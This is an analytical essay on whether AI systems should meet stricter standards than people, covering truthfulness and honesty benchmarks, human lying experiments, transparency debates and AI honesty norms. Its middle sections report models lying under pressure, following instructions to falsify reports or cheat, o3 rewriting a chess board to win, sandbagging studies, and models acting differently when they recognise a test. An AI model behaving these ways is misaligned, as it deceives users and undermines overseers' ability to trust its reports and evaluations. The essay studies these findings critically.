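*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They ask, for example, whether coughing can stop a heart attack, how long a goldfish remembers things and where fortune cookies come from. The paper reports that the best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for humans.

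The human score came from one outside researcher, whom Lin and colleagues recruited to answer 250 randomly chosen questions with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes each. They marked 6% of the answers false, but suspected that about a third of these reflected disagreement with their marking rather than a mistake. Based on this sample, the same person would probably score between 91% and 97% on the full set, but a single participant can't show how much people differ.

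Ordinary respondents who could not look anything up would probably score much lower than the published human score of 94%, since the questions target common misconceptions. Suppose that 30% of people hold the average misconception in the set. A typical person who answered every question would then be right about 70% of the time. A model that scored 80% would be more truthful than that person but still 14 points below the published human score. The 94% is a reasonable standard for an assistant that is supposed to check its facts, but it doesn't show that people in general are more truthful than models.

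The choice of questions also worked against GPT-3. Lin and colleagues tested draft questions on it and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 after seeing what kinds of question it got wrong. They didn't discard questions that the human participant would have found easy. This selection can't explain the whole gap, because other model families, which weren't used to select the questions, also did badly.

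The scoring helped GPT-3, however, because it counted "I have no comment" as truthful, and the prompt behind GPT-3's best score told it to give that reply unless it was completely certain. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the participant's. That is a gap of 66 points, compared with 36 for truthfulness alone.

These model scores are now out of date. In 2021, larger models tended to be less truthful than smaller ones, and Lin and colleagues thought this was probably because larger models had learned common misconceptions more thoroughly from human writing. GPT-3 may have done badly on these questions partly because its answers were too much like the public's. The trend later reversed with even larger models.

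### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

A model can raise its TruthfulQA score just by knowing more. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed the test in *The MASK Benchmark* to avoid this. Each scenario gives the model a reason to say something false, such as a request to write a press statement that the truth would undermine. In separate conversations, the researchers ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the answers are consistent, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. They leave open whether models believe things the way people do.

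A reply under pressure that contradicts this belief counts as a lie. One fact in the test is whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).

| Answer when asked neutrally | Answer under pressure | Accurate belief? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Honest |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | Lie |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | Honest |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | Lie, although the statement is true |
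| Above 5% | Discusses poverty without committing itself | Yes | Evasion |
| Changes from one attempt to the next | Not above 5% | No stable belief | No lie |

Ren and colleagues tested 30 widely used models. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the scenarios, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Every model was honest in fewer than half of the scenarios, because many of the replies that weren't lies were evasive or concerned facts on which the model had no stable belief. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs, but they did not lie less.

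The headline score is the share of replies that are not lies, so a model can score well by being evasive or ignorant. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in 13.1% of the scenarios, half as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it was honest in 13.9%, compared with Claude's 47.6%. *Smarter Models Lie Less*, a forum post, criticizes the scoring for the same reason and favors reporting the share of honest replies.

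Lying rates were higher when Ren and colleagues ran each scenario ten times, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet lying at least once in 42.1% of scenarios and GPT-4o in 63.0%. Pooling attempts this way makes models look worse because a single lie counts against them. It made people look better at the ARC-AGI puzzles, where one success was enough.

Newer models score much higher. The best score about 96% on Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard with 500 unpublished scenarios. The table also includes some results published by developers. These come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarizes Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model), and from xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*.

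| Model | Score | Source and measure |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 37.0% | Ren and colleagues, replies that were not lies |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | Ren and colleagues, replies that were not lies |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking) | 95.3% | Scale Labs, the same measure on unpublished scenarios |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.3% | *Honesty & Hallucinations*, "honesty rate" |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.4% | *Honesty & Hallucinations*, "honesty rate" |
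| Grok 4.6 | 98.1% | xAI, replies that were not lies, with obvious role-play excused |

The rows are only roughly comparable, and progress has not been steady. Grok 4.6 gave dishonest replies 1.90% of the time, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

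The early scores are also weak evidence of how often models lied in ordinary use. The people who wrote the scenarios were trying to make seven particular models lie, and Ren and colleagues dropped or rewrote scenarios that did not produce a deceptive reply. A person tested only in situations where they were known to have lied would look very dishonest too.

Neither Ren and colleagues nor Scale Labs gives a human baseline, so we don't know how many people would write the false press statement if an experimenter gave them the same job and instructions. A human version would also have the same problem as the hint test, because people would remember the neutral question.

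### How much people lie when it pays

Economists have studied human lying with a much simpler test. A participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, and the researcher pays them that amount. Nobody can tell whether a particular report is true, but honest reports should average 3.5, so a higher average reveals lying in the group.

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined the results of 90 studies that used this test or a similar one, such as privately flipping a coin. The studies included more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. Abeler and colleagues found that "people lie surprisingly little", whereas economists had long assumed that people would misreport whenever it paid. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

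This doesn't mean that three-quarters of people were honest, because different amounts of lying can produce the same average report. In the die-roll test, always reporting a six raises a person's average from 3.5 to 6, so giving up three-quarters of that gain leaves an average of about 4.1. The average would be this high if a quarter of people reported a six whatever they rolled and the rest told the truth. About 21% of all reports would then be false, since some of the people who always report a six would really have rolled one. But the average would be the same if about 63% of people raised their true number by one. Researchers can distinguish the two patterns by looking at how often each number is reported, because every number below six becomes rarer in the first pattern and only ones become rarer in the second.

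Abeler and colleagues tested many explanations against the data and concluded that people mainly want to be honest and to be seen as honest. The second motive matters for any comparison with models because it implies that people behave differently depending on what others can infer about them. The test makes lies unusually hard to detect, yet participants still passed up most of what they could have gained by lying. Abeler and colleagues also cite several studies in which behaviour in this test correlated well with cheating outside the laboratory.

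Lying about a die roll is still a narrow kind of lie, because it only takes money from a research budget and misleads no one about anything they care about. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, in *The Truth About Lies*, reviewed 565 experiments that also included sender–receiver games, in which one player can profit by giving another false information. These games are closer to the scenarios in MASK, where somebody may act on the false statement. Gerlach and colleagues describe earlier findings on when people are dishonest as partly unclear and even contradictory, which is a reason not to treat any single figure as the human rate of lying.

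Surveys of everyday lying ask people how many lies they told in a day, whereas MASK measures how often a model lies when tempted to. These figures are hard to compare without knowing how often people were tempted. Someone who told one lie in a day lied half the time if they were tempted twice, but 2% of the time if they were tempted fifty times. The surveys also depend on people reporting their lies honestly, and on what they count as a lie. Many everyday lies are polite ones, such as praising an unwanted present, and MASK has no equivalent because it leaves out matters of opinion and falsehoods without consequences.

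Comparing Grok 2's 63.0% or Claude Sonnet 4's 4.7% with the results for the die-rollers, most of whom were honest, doesn't show whether models lie more or less than people. Any die-rollers who lied did so to earn money for themselves, whereas the models had nothing to gain and were often doing what their instructions encouraged. A fair comparison would give people and models the same request.

### Cheating on someone else's behalf

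Some of the experiments in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) compared people with language models. In these experiments, participants acting as principals gave an agent instructions in ordinary language for a task in which cheating paid. The agent, which was either another person or a model, then carried out the task.

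The people giving instructions did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to, but machines were far more likely than human agents to follow fully dishonest instructions. A summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, likewise describes machines as often more willing than people to follow such instructions.

This is better evidence than any comparison of MASK with die rolls, since both people and machines were asked to cheat for somebody else. It shows a difference in compliance, which is narrower than a difference in honesty. The person making the request had already decided to cheat, and a machine that obeys may never cheat unasked. A person who refuses may also be protecting their reputation or self-image, the motives that Abeler and colleagues identified. The experiment shows that whatever concern for honesty the machines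 had was less likely to stop them than people's was, but it does not establish that they had none.

Human agents act as a check on dishonest employers when they refuse to carry out dishonest requests. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of every 100 managers would ask an assistant to falsify a sales report. Human assistants who comply half the time would produce 15 false reports, while a machine that complies nine times in ten would produce 27, even though the managers are equally dishonest in both cases.

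The way people give instructions can also increase the number of requests to cheat. An earlier version of the paper, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, describes experiments in which people could get a machine to cheat without telling it what to do, either by choosing the examples it learned from or by setting it a general goal. Requests for cheating increased under both arrangements, whether people chose to delegate or had to. If 50 of the 100 managers were willing to set a goal that they knew would lead to falsification, the machine in the example would produce 45 false reports without any manager having to write a dishonest instruction.

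Köbis and colleagues also tested guardrails, extra instructions telling the model not to cheat. Guardrails that explicitly prohibited cheating on the specific task reduced compliance but usually did not eliminate it. This is a modest result, since whoever writes such a rule has to foresee the task. General appeals to honesty can also help. Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be "honest and truthful" before the MASK scenarios, which raised the honesty scores of two small models, Llama 2 7B and 13B, by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points. Both models still lied in many scenarios.

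The models in these studies are older than those with the highest MASK scores. A model that now refuses to write a false press statement might also refuse to cheat for a principal. This is an open question because compliance could depend on how serious the lie seems, and lying for a few extra points in an experiment may seem less serious than spreading public disinformation.

### When a false statement counts as a lie

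Most definitions of lying require the speaker to make a false statement, believe that it is false, and intend the listener to accept it. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) similarly defines lying as "knowingly making false statements intended to be received as true", and uses MASK to measure it. MASK checks what the model believes by asking neutral questions, but it doesn't check whether the model intends to mislead. Ren and colleagues write that this intent is built into the scenarios, so a model that contradicts its belief is counted as intending to mislead.

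As further evidence, they took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its reply had been true. Its answers agreed with the MASK verdicts in 83.6% of cases. However, GPT-4o could reread the reply before answering, just as the models in the choice-swapping experiment could reread their earlier choices. Its answers show that it could recognise a false statement afterwards, but not what led to the statement.

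In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that researchers read intent into models' behaviour far too readily. They criticise research on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not want, and compare it with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, but they did not count how often she produced meaningless combinations. When Herbert Terrace recorded and counted everything another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, signed, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

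Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in the research on deception by models.

- Anecdotes lose their context. In a famous case, GPT-4 told a worker hired online that it was visually impaired, so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out robots. A researcher had suggested using the hiring site, and had operated it for the model.
- Controls are missing or too weak. One study told models to answer questions badly and found that they did. The result fits an ability to hide knowledge, but also a plain habit of following instructions.
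- Innocent mistakes can count as misconduct. A study of cheating at chess treated some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, although a bad move would look the same. The finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games doesn't have this problem.
- An alarming story can make an ordinary result look sinister. A model with conflicting instructions about whether to shut down may waver between them. It might also waver if one instruction told it to recommend one dessert and another said that a different dessert was better, and nobody would call that a threat.

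Reading too much intent into a machine's behaviour is a form of anthropomorphism, but here it makes people judge the machine more harshly. Summerfield and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of inferring intent with a tennis player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. One bad call could be an honest mistake, so we would look for a pattern, such as whether the errors always favour the player. The same kind of evidence would help us judge a model. If it makes false statements more often when they help it reach a goal, and answers correctly when nothing is at stake, error becomes a poor explanation for them.

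MASK meets much of this criticism. It counts lies across more than a thousand scenarios instead of reporting striking ones, and its neutral questions rule out most simple ignorance. The model may still be playing a part, however. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly, which tells us little about how the actor behaves off stage. The same false press statement would be a lie if a press officer sent it to a newspaper, but not if someone wrote it in a drama class. Ren and colleagues tried to exclude obvious fiction, but a model that receives only text may have little basis for telling which situation it is in.

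xAI's latest marking rule excuses replies in which the model is obviously playing a role and is aware of it. This is a sensible response to the actor problem, and it also improves the developer's own score. The change can have practical consequences. According to the forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI had set a limit of 50% dishonesty on MASK and then released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a risk ranking of leading models in which MASK is one of six tests. If developers mark their own models' role-play leniently, outsiders need to see the excused replies to judge whether a reader would have taken them as sincere.

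Summerfield and colleagues anticipate several replies to their criticism, including that a single case of deception is enough to show that the danger is real. They answer that without repeated tests, nobody can tell a lasting tendency from an accident. They are right that repeated tests are needed to learn how often a model deceives, but one well-documented case can refute a claim that a model never does, and people who design safeguards for rare disasters may reasonably act on it.

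Another reply is that a model can deceive people while following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues accept that obedient deception could do harm, but find it much less worrying than a model that forms harmful goals by itself. This distinction is important for judging what a model wants, but matters less for judging whether it lied. An accountant who falsifies a return because a client asked has still lied to the tax office, and few people would accept "I was following instructions" as a defence. The results of Köbis and colleagues also make obedience look less reassuring, because the machines differed from people in being more likely to follow instructions.

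There is now evidence against an objection from Summerfield and colleagues, that a model may be able to tell a transcript of a test from an ordinary conversation without knowing when it is being tested itself. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (November 2026), the forum user cheema described results from Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, which examined the model's internal activity during its own tests. The audit found that in 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a choice it made. An AI judge produced the scores, but they concern the model's own situation rather than somebody else's transcript.

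The same result makes honesty scores harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may lie less in it than elsewhere. As cheema notes, Anthropic's report gives little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction. People in experiments also know they are being studied, and they care about appearing honest. The die-roll test deals with this by making it impossible to catch any individual lying. A comparable test for models would hide the signs of an evaluation. Researchers could then give people the same messages and the same role, and leave them equally unsure whether anyone was checking.

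## When a stricter standard for machines is justified

The fact that people also fail a test can refute one criticism of a machine but be irrelevant to another. This depends largely on whether the critic was asking if the system has an ability, if it does better than the person it would replace, or if it is safe to rely on.

| Question | What to compare the system with | What follows if people fail too |
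|---|---|---|
| Does it have the ability? | People who clearly have the ability, tested in the same way | Failure does not show that the ability is missing |
| Does it do better than the person it would replace? | That person, with their usual tools and help | The system has less to beat |
| Is it safe to rely on? | The harm that the setting can tolerate, given its checks | Nothing yet |

In the imaginary housing charity, the system read 88 of 100 tenancy agreements correctly and the evening volunteer read 79. Suppose the volunteer feels unsure about 15 of the 21 agreements they misread and asks an adviser, who corrects them. Six wrong answers then reach tenants. If the system flags only two of its 12 errors for the adviser, ten wrong answers reach tenants. The system reads agreements more accurately than the volunteer, but replacing the volunteer with it would mislead more tenants.

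Someone who says that ten is too many isn't applying a double standard, as long as they would also object to a volunteer who let ten through. Human performance matters to safety when a person is the only alternative, but the charity then has to compare the whole of each arrangement, including who checks the answers and what happens to a tenant who gets a wrong one. A test score covers only part of that.

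### Errors repeated in every copy

A human adviser with a mistaken idea about rent increases misleads only their own clients, while a model with the same idea can mislead everyone who asks. A thousand human advisers also make many errors, but their errors vary more than a model's, so the usual remedy of asking for a second opinion works better with them.

Suppose the charity has two readers for each agreement and calls in an adviser whenever they disagree. Every answer is yes or no, so a mistake gets through only if both readers make it.

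| Two readers | Mistakes that get through, per 100 | Agreements sent to the adviser, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Two volunteers with unrelated errors | 4.4 | 33 |
| Two copies of the system with identical errors | 12 | 0 |
| A volunteer and the system, with unrelated errors | 2.5 | 28 |

Two copies of the better reader make the worst pair because they make the same mistakes. Real cases are less extreme, because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, and volunteers who took the same course share some mistakes. A developer who finds a shared error can also correct it in every copy. Shared errors are therefore a stronger reason for thorough testing before release and independent checks afterwards than for a higher pass mark.

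Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people can have as wide an influence as machines. A supreme court's ruling binds every citizen, and some officials can send an army to war. They argue that the standard should depend on the stakes, whoever or whatever makes the decision. I think they are right, so any person or system whose mistakes reach millions of people at once should face stricter checks. That includes many AI systems, but not a small program that one charity uses.

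### Familiar failures

Zerilli and colleagues also argue that algorithms are about as transparent as people, so demanding more transparency from algorithms is mostly unfair. The philosopher Scott Hill replies in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that equal transparency does not mean equal safety. Human thinking is opaque, but it is similar from person to person, changes slowly, and has a long track record. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals, so their hidden processes may lead to decisions that no person would make.

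Hill's extreme example is the fear that an AI could destroy humanity by carrying out its instructions in some strange way. The more ordinary example is discrimination. People have learned to look for the ways humans discriminate, but an algorithm may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. Hill adds that the same caution would apply to new kinds of humans who changed as fast and varied as much as AI systems do, so the stricter standard does not depend on the system being a machine.

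This argument depends on the facts about each system. A narrow program with ten years of records may be more predictable than a new employee. Hill's claim that human opacity is safe is also too generous, since people with hidden motives have started many frauds and wars. Institutions give us some protection from such people by limiting what any one of them can do.

The institutions that check people's conduct developed around human faults. A volunteer, for example, has references and a supervisor, and may lose the position after a serious mistake. Some people argue that algorithms need more transparency because nobody can punish them. Zerilli and colleagues answer that punishment exists to counter bad motives, which machines do not have. Their answer is more convincing for the scoring tools of 2019 than for language models that lie when their instructions encourage it. Punishment and liability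 also give organisations a reason to prevent mistakes and compensate victims, and a company that runs a model can be punished and held liable.

Zerilli and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that appeals are a weaker check on people than they seem. Higher courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility, and research suggests that prejudicial publicity affects judges much as it affects jurors. Anyone who trusts human decisions more because of such checks should find out how many errors the checks catch. The case for a stricter standard also weakens as a system's failures become better known and institutions adapt to them.

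### When human difficulty is a poor guide

Tests designed for people rely on assumptions about people. Someone who can do calculus can nearly always add fractions, so an examiner does not need to check. A model that does calculus may still fail at something much easier, so its exam result is weaker evidence of its other abilities than a student's would be.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied whether people allow for this. They measured the difficulty of 414 multiple-choice problems from international mathematics tests by the share of people who got each one wrong. People solved about 95% of the easiest tenth and 21% of the hardest tenth. The 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% overall and failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, a pattern that none of the human test-takers showed.

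The researchers then asked 222 people to predict how a random person would do on some of the problems, and 911 others to predict how ChatGPT would do. For every ten points of human difficulty, predictions fell by 6.5 percentage points for the person and by 3.2 for ChatGPT. Participants seem to have partly recognised that ChatGPT was different from a person, but its actual results hardly depended on human difficulty. Participants also lowered their estimates of ChatGPT more after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one, and raised them more after seeing it solve a hard problem than an easy one.

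Another experiment tested whether experience corrects the mistake. Participants chose between a human and an AI 60 times, and learned after each choice whether their pick had solved the problem. The humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then chose who should solve ten more of each kind. Giving the humans the easy problems and the AI the hard ones would yield 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for using only the AI and 10.1 for using only humans.

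When the AI had a name and typed its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants chose the best split and 34% gave the AI everything. When it was presented as a "black box", 73% chose the best split and 15% gave it everything. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. In this case, overusing the AI did little harm, and rejecting it altogether would have done much more.

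Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot for parents. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents real answers that other parents had rated as equally useless, but some were more reasonable mistakes than others. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more understandable error than advice on baby food. Among those who saw the less reasonable mistakes, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Only about six people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second went on to use it.

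Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but these findings are about their users. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a similar result from Vafa and colleagues. Their participants could use a person's performance on one task to predict that person's performance on another, but did poorly when the subject was a language model.

Testing a model on easy tasks that nobody would bother to give a qualified professional is therefore reasonable. The same evidence also makes one absurd mistake a weaker sign of general incompetence in a model than in a person, so a critic who uses it to discount a model's exam score should also discount the model's absurd mistakes.

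### How much explanation to require

Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should have to give the same kind of explanation for their decisions as people do. A loan officer who refuses an application, for example, may explain the decision in a few sentences and isn't expected to describe their brain. Zerilli and colleagues criticise a 2018 report by a UK House of Lords committee, which opposed using any AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. Such a rule could keep more accurate systems out of medicine and the courts while people whose explanations are just as incomplete continue to decide.

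Zerilli and colleagues recommend explanations that list which factors counted and what would have changed the result. For example, an insurer might tell a driver that they would have qualified for the cheapest policy if no more than 10% of their driving had been at night. Zerilli and colleagues allow a stricter standard where machines could become much more accurate and fair than people. They see no such case for transparency, because they knew of nobody who had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people.

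Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) argue that a stricter standard for machines can be justified. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. Investigators needed to know that the control system's design relied heavily on a single sensor, which had malfunctioned. An explanation that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down would have left that out. People choose a program's design and can usually inspect and change it more easily than a brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh hold people more responsible for how a program works than for how a brain does. They also mention that people have a right to privacy that machines lack, which may be another reason to look inside a machine but not a person.

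The two sides partly have different audiences in mind. A driver who wants a cheaper policy needs to know about the night driving and would get no help from a wiring diagram, but an investigator needs the diagram. Zerilli and colleagues accept that decisions should be as transparent as possible when little is sacrificed, so if a system is easier to inspect, that is a reason to ask for more transparency.

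Günther and Kasirzadeh also point out that a network may rely on combinations of pixels that match no human concept. Any explanation in terms of beliefs and reasons would then be an approximation, and could be wrong. They conclude that we have to explain such a system by its design. However, a list of a billion multiplications may be accurate and still not help anyone predict the system's next decision. Testing such a system better, or not using it, may do more good than a longer explanation.

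Requiring that stated reasons be tested is a strict standard, but machines can meet it more easily than people. The insurer can run the same application again with less night driving and see whether the price changes, whereas a human officer would remember the first application. Models often leave planted hints out of their written reasoning, so this check is worth making even when the stated reasons sound complete.

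### White lies

Some people want machines to be more honest than most good people are. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods". This category is broader than lies and easier to assess, because it doesn't require proof of an intention to deceive. Institutions would evaluate systems before and after release, and the standards could rise over time. Evans and colleagues warned that political interests might capture these institutions and use them for censorship.

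The proposal has a human precedent, since a doctor can be liable for a careless mistake as well as for a lie. It is stricter than the standard for ordinary conversation, where someone who repeats a common myth has done nothing very wrong. Because it covers both accuracy and honesty, a developer would still need a test like MASK to tell them apart.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says Claude should not tell even the white lies that many people consider fine, such as saying they love a present they dislike. Claude may keep an opinion to itself, but it should "basically never" lie to or actively deceive anyone it talks to. The document gives two reasons that apply more to AI than to people. The first is that as AI systems become more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what they say. The second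 is that Claude talks to so many people that a lie that seems kind in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

Praise illustrates the second reason. If a model praises every poem, no poet, however good, can learn anything from its praise. A friend who does the same misleads only a few people, and they may already know not to take the compliments literally. This difference supports a stricter standard of honesty on matters where people might act on what the model says, but less so for harmless courtesies that neither side takes as information.

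One objection is that the rule sacrifices kindness. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz follows a similarly strict personal code, but acknowledges in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that many good people tell white lies more freely. Anthropic answers that a model can be kind through what it chooses to emphasise. If someone asks whether they could have saved a pet that died of a preventable illness, Claude should not claim nothing could have been done, but it can say that hindsight brings a clarity they didn't have at the time.

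This is a humane reply, but the owner may still conclude from it that nothing could have been done. The constitution also forbids creating false impressions through selective emphasis, so the model has to judge when comforting someone becomes deceptive. Declining to answer can also reveal an opinion. If everyone knows that a model never gives false praise, a poet who asks for its opinion and gets a polite refusal can guess that the opinion was unfavorable.

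Another objection, from a reader's comment on Mowshowitz's newsletter, is that a general rule against saying anything false would discourage fiction. Anthropic avoids most of this problem by applying the rule only to sincere assertions. Claude can write a story, argue a case it doesn't believe or play a character, because both Claude and the user know that it isn't speaking for itself. A business can also give Claude another name and personality, but Claude must not claim to be human when someone sincerely asks.

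The standard is Anthropic's goal, and the company acknowledges that Claude does not always meet it. Anthropic also says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the document. So users still need test results to decide whether to trust a particular answer, however strict the standard is.

### The sceptics' answer

Many people who doubt that AI systems understand anything reject the charge of bias. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote a book about the flaws of the human mind, says he doesn't consider human intelligence the ideal. He sees intelligence as many separate abilities, so machines can be far ahead of people at arithmetic and far behind at flexible thinking. He thinks AI should make up for our weaknesses instead of copying them.

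Marcus's list of what AI does badly is old, but his point about purpose still holds. If a calculator made as many mistakes as a person, nobody would accept "people get sums wrong too" as an excuse. That reply would be relevant only if the complaint were that the calculator couldn't add at all.

A second answer is that people and models can reach the same judgement by different routes. Walter Quattrociocchi's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (Scientific American, 2026) describes experiments on this. In one, 50 people and six language models rated the credibility of news sources and justified their ratings. The models often reached similar conclusions to the people, but their justifications drew on patterns in language, while the people referred to facts, past events and experience. Quattrociocchi concludes that models cannot form beliefs or check what they say against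 the world.

If the methods do differ, that matters for reliability, because methods that agree on familiar cases may disagree on a new one. But written justifications are weak evidence of how anyone reached a judgement. People defended photographs they had not chosen, and a model described schoolbook addition after adding by another method. The participants may also have cited past events because sensible readers are expected to give such reasons. Changing one feature of a news source at a time and measuring how the ratings changed would give better evidence for both groups.

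In *The Mimicry Trap*, the biologist Giorgio Gilestro criticises denials that no evidence could change, in which someone accepts that a performance is impressive but calls it imitation because of who or what produced it. His example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston whose poetry was so accomplished that printers refused to believe she had written it. In 1772, eighteen prominent men questioned her and confirmed that she had. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet, without pointing to any fault in the poems. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing the form of the two arguments, not the wrongs involved.

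Gilestro applies the same criticism to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who holds that AI has agency but no intelligence. In Gilestro's reconstruction, Floridi argues that language models are not intelligent because intelligence requires processing meanings and they process only the form of text. If every good answer counts as more processing of form, no answer could count against the conclusion.

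Gilestro therefore asks sceptics to say what would convince them that a model is doing more than imitating. The criterion must be measurable, set in advance, and also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. Quattrociocchi's claim that a model cannot represent truth should have to meet these requirements. Gilestro cites a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, from which researchers recovered an accurate representation of the board. That counts against the idea that such networks contain nothing but word statistics, though it doesn't show that a chatbot can tell true statements from false ones.

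Denying that an AI system understands is not always a mistake, even if no evidence could falsify the denial. Someone may define understanding so that it requires a body, just as most people define swimming so that submarines don't do it. But this definition is a choice about words, so a sceptic shouldn't use it to predict that the system will fail at any task. Enthusiasts should also be able to say what failure would change their minds. If they can't, they are no more responsive to evidence than such a sceptic.

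Gilestro also imagines finding an identical language model on an alien probe, with no record of how it was made. He suspects many people would be more willing to call it intelligent. They would probably also be far less willing to let it run a hospital. Both reactions can be reasonable, because knowing how a system was built matters differently when judging what it can do than when deciding whether to depend on it.

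### Trusting fluent machines too easily

People also hold machines to looser standards than they hold one another. Quattrociocchi calls the error of mistaking fluent language for knowledge "epistemia." His example is a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never examined a body. The doctor's explanations would sound right, but most patients would want to know about the missing experience before relying on them. Many people ask a chatbot for medical advice without looking for any equivalent of a doctor's training or record.

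In one experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people tended to overestimate how well AI agents would do relative to themselves. They expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, and largely kept this belief after seeing evidence against it. Such assumptions can lead to worse work. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a study in which highly trained consultants did worse with access to GPT-4 when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities.

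The absurd answer that made parents lose faith in Dewey was the safer kind of mistake. A parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food knows at once that the answer is wrong, but may not notice when plausible advice is mistaken. Someone who checks a model's work only when it looks strange will miss the errors most likely to do harm, so the charity should have its adviser review a random sample of the system's answers, including those that read well.
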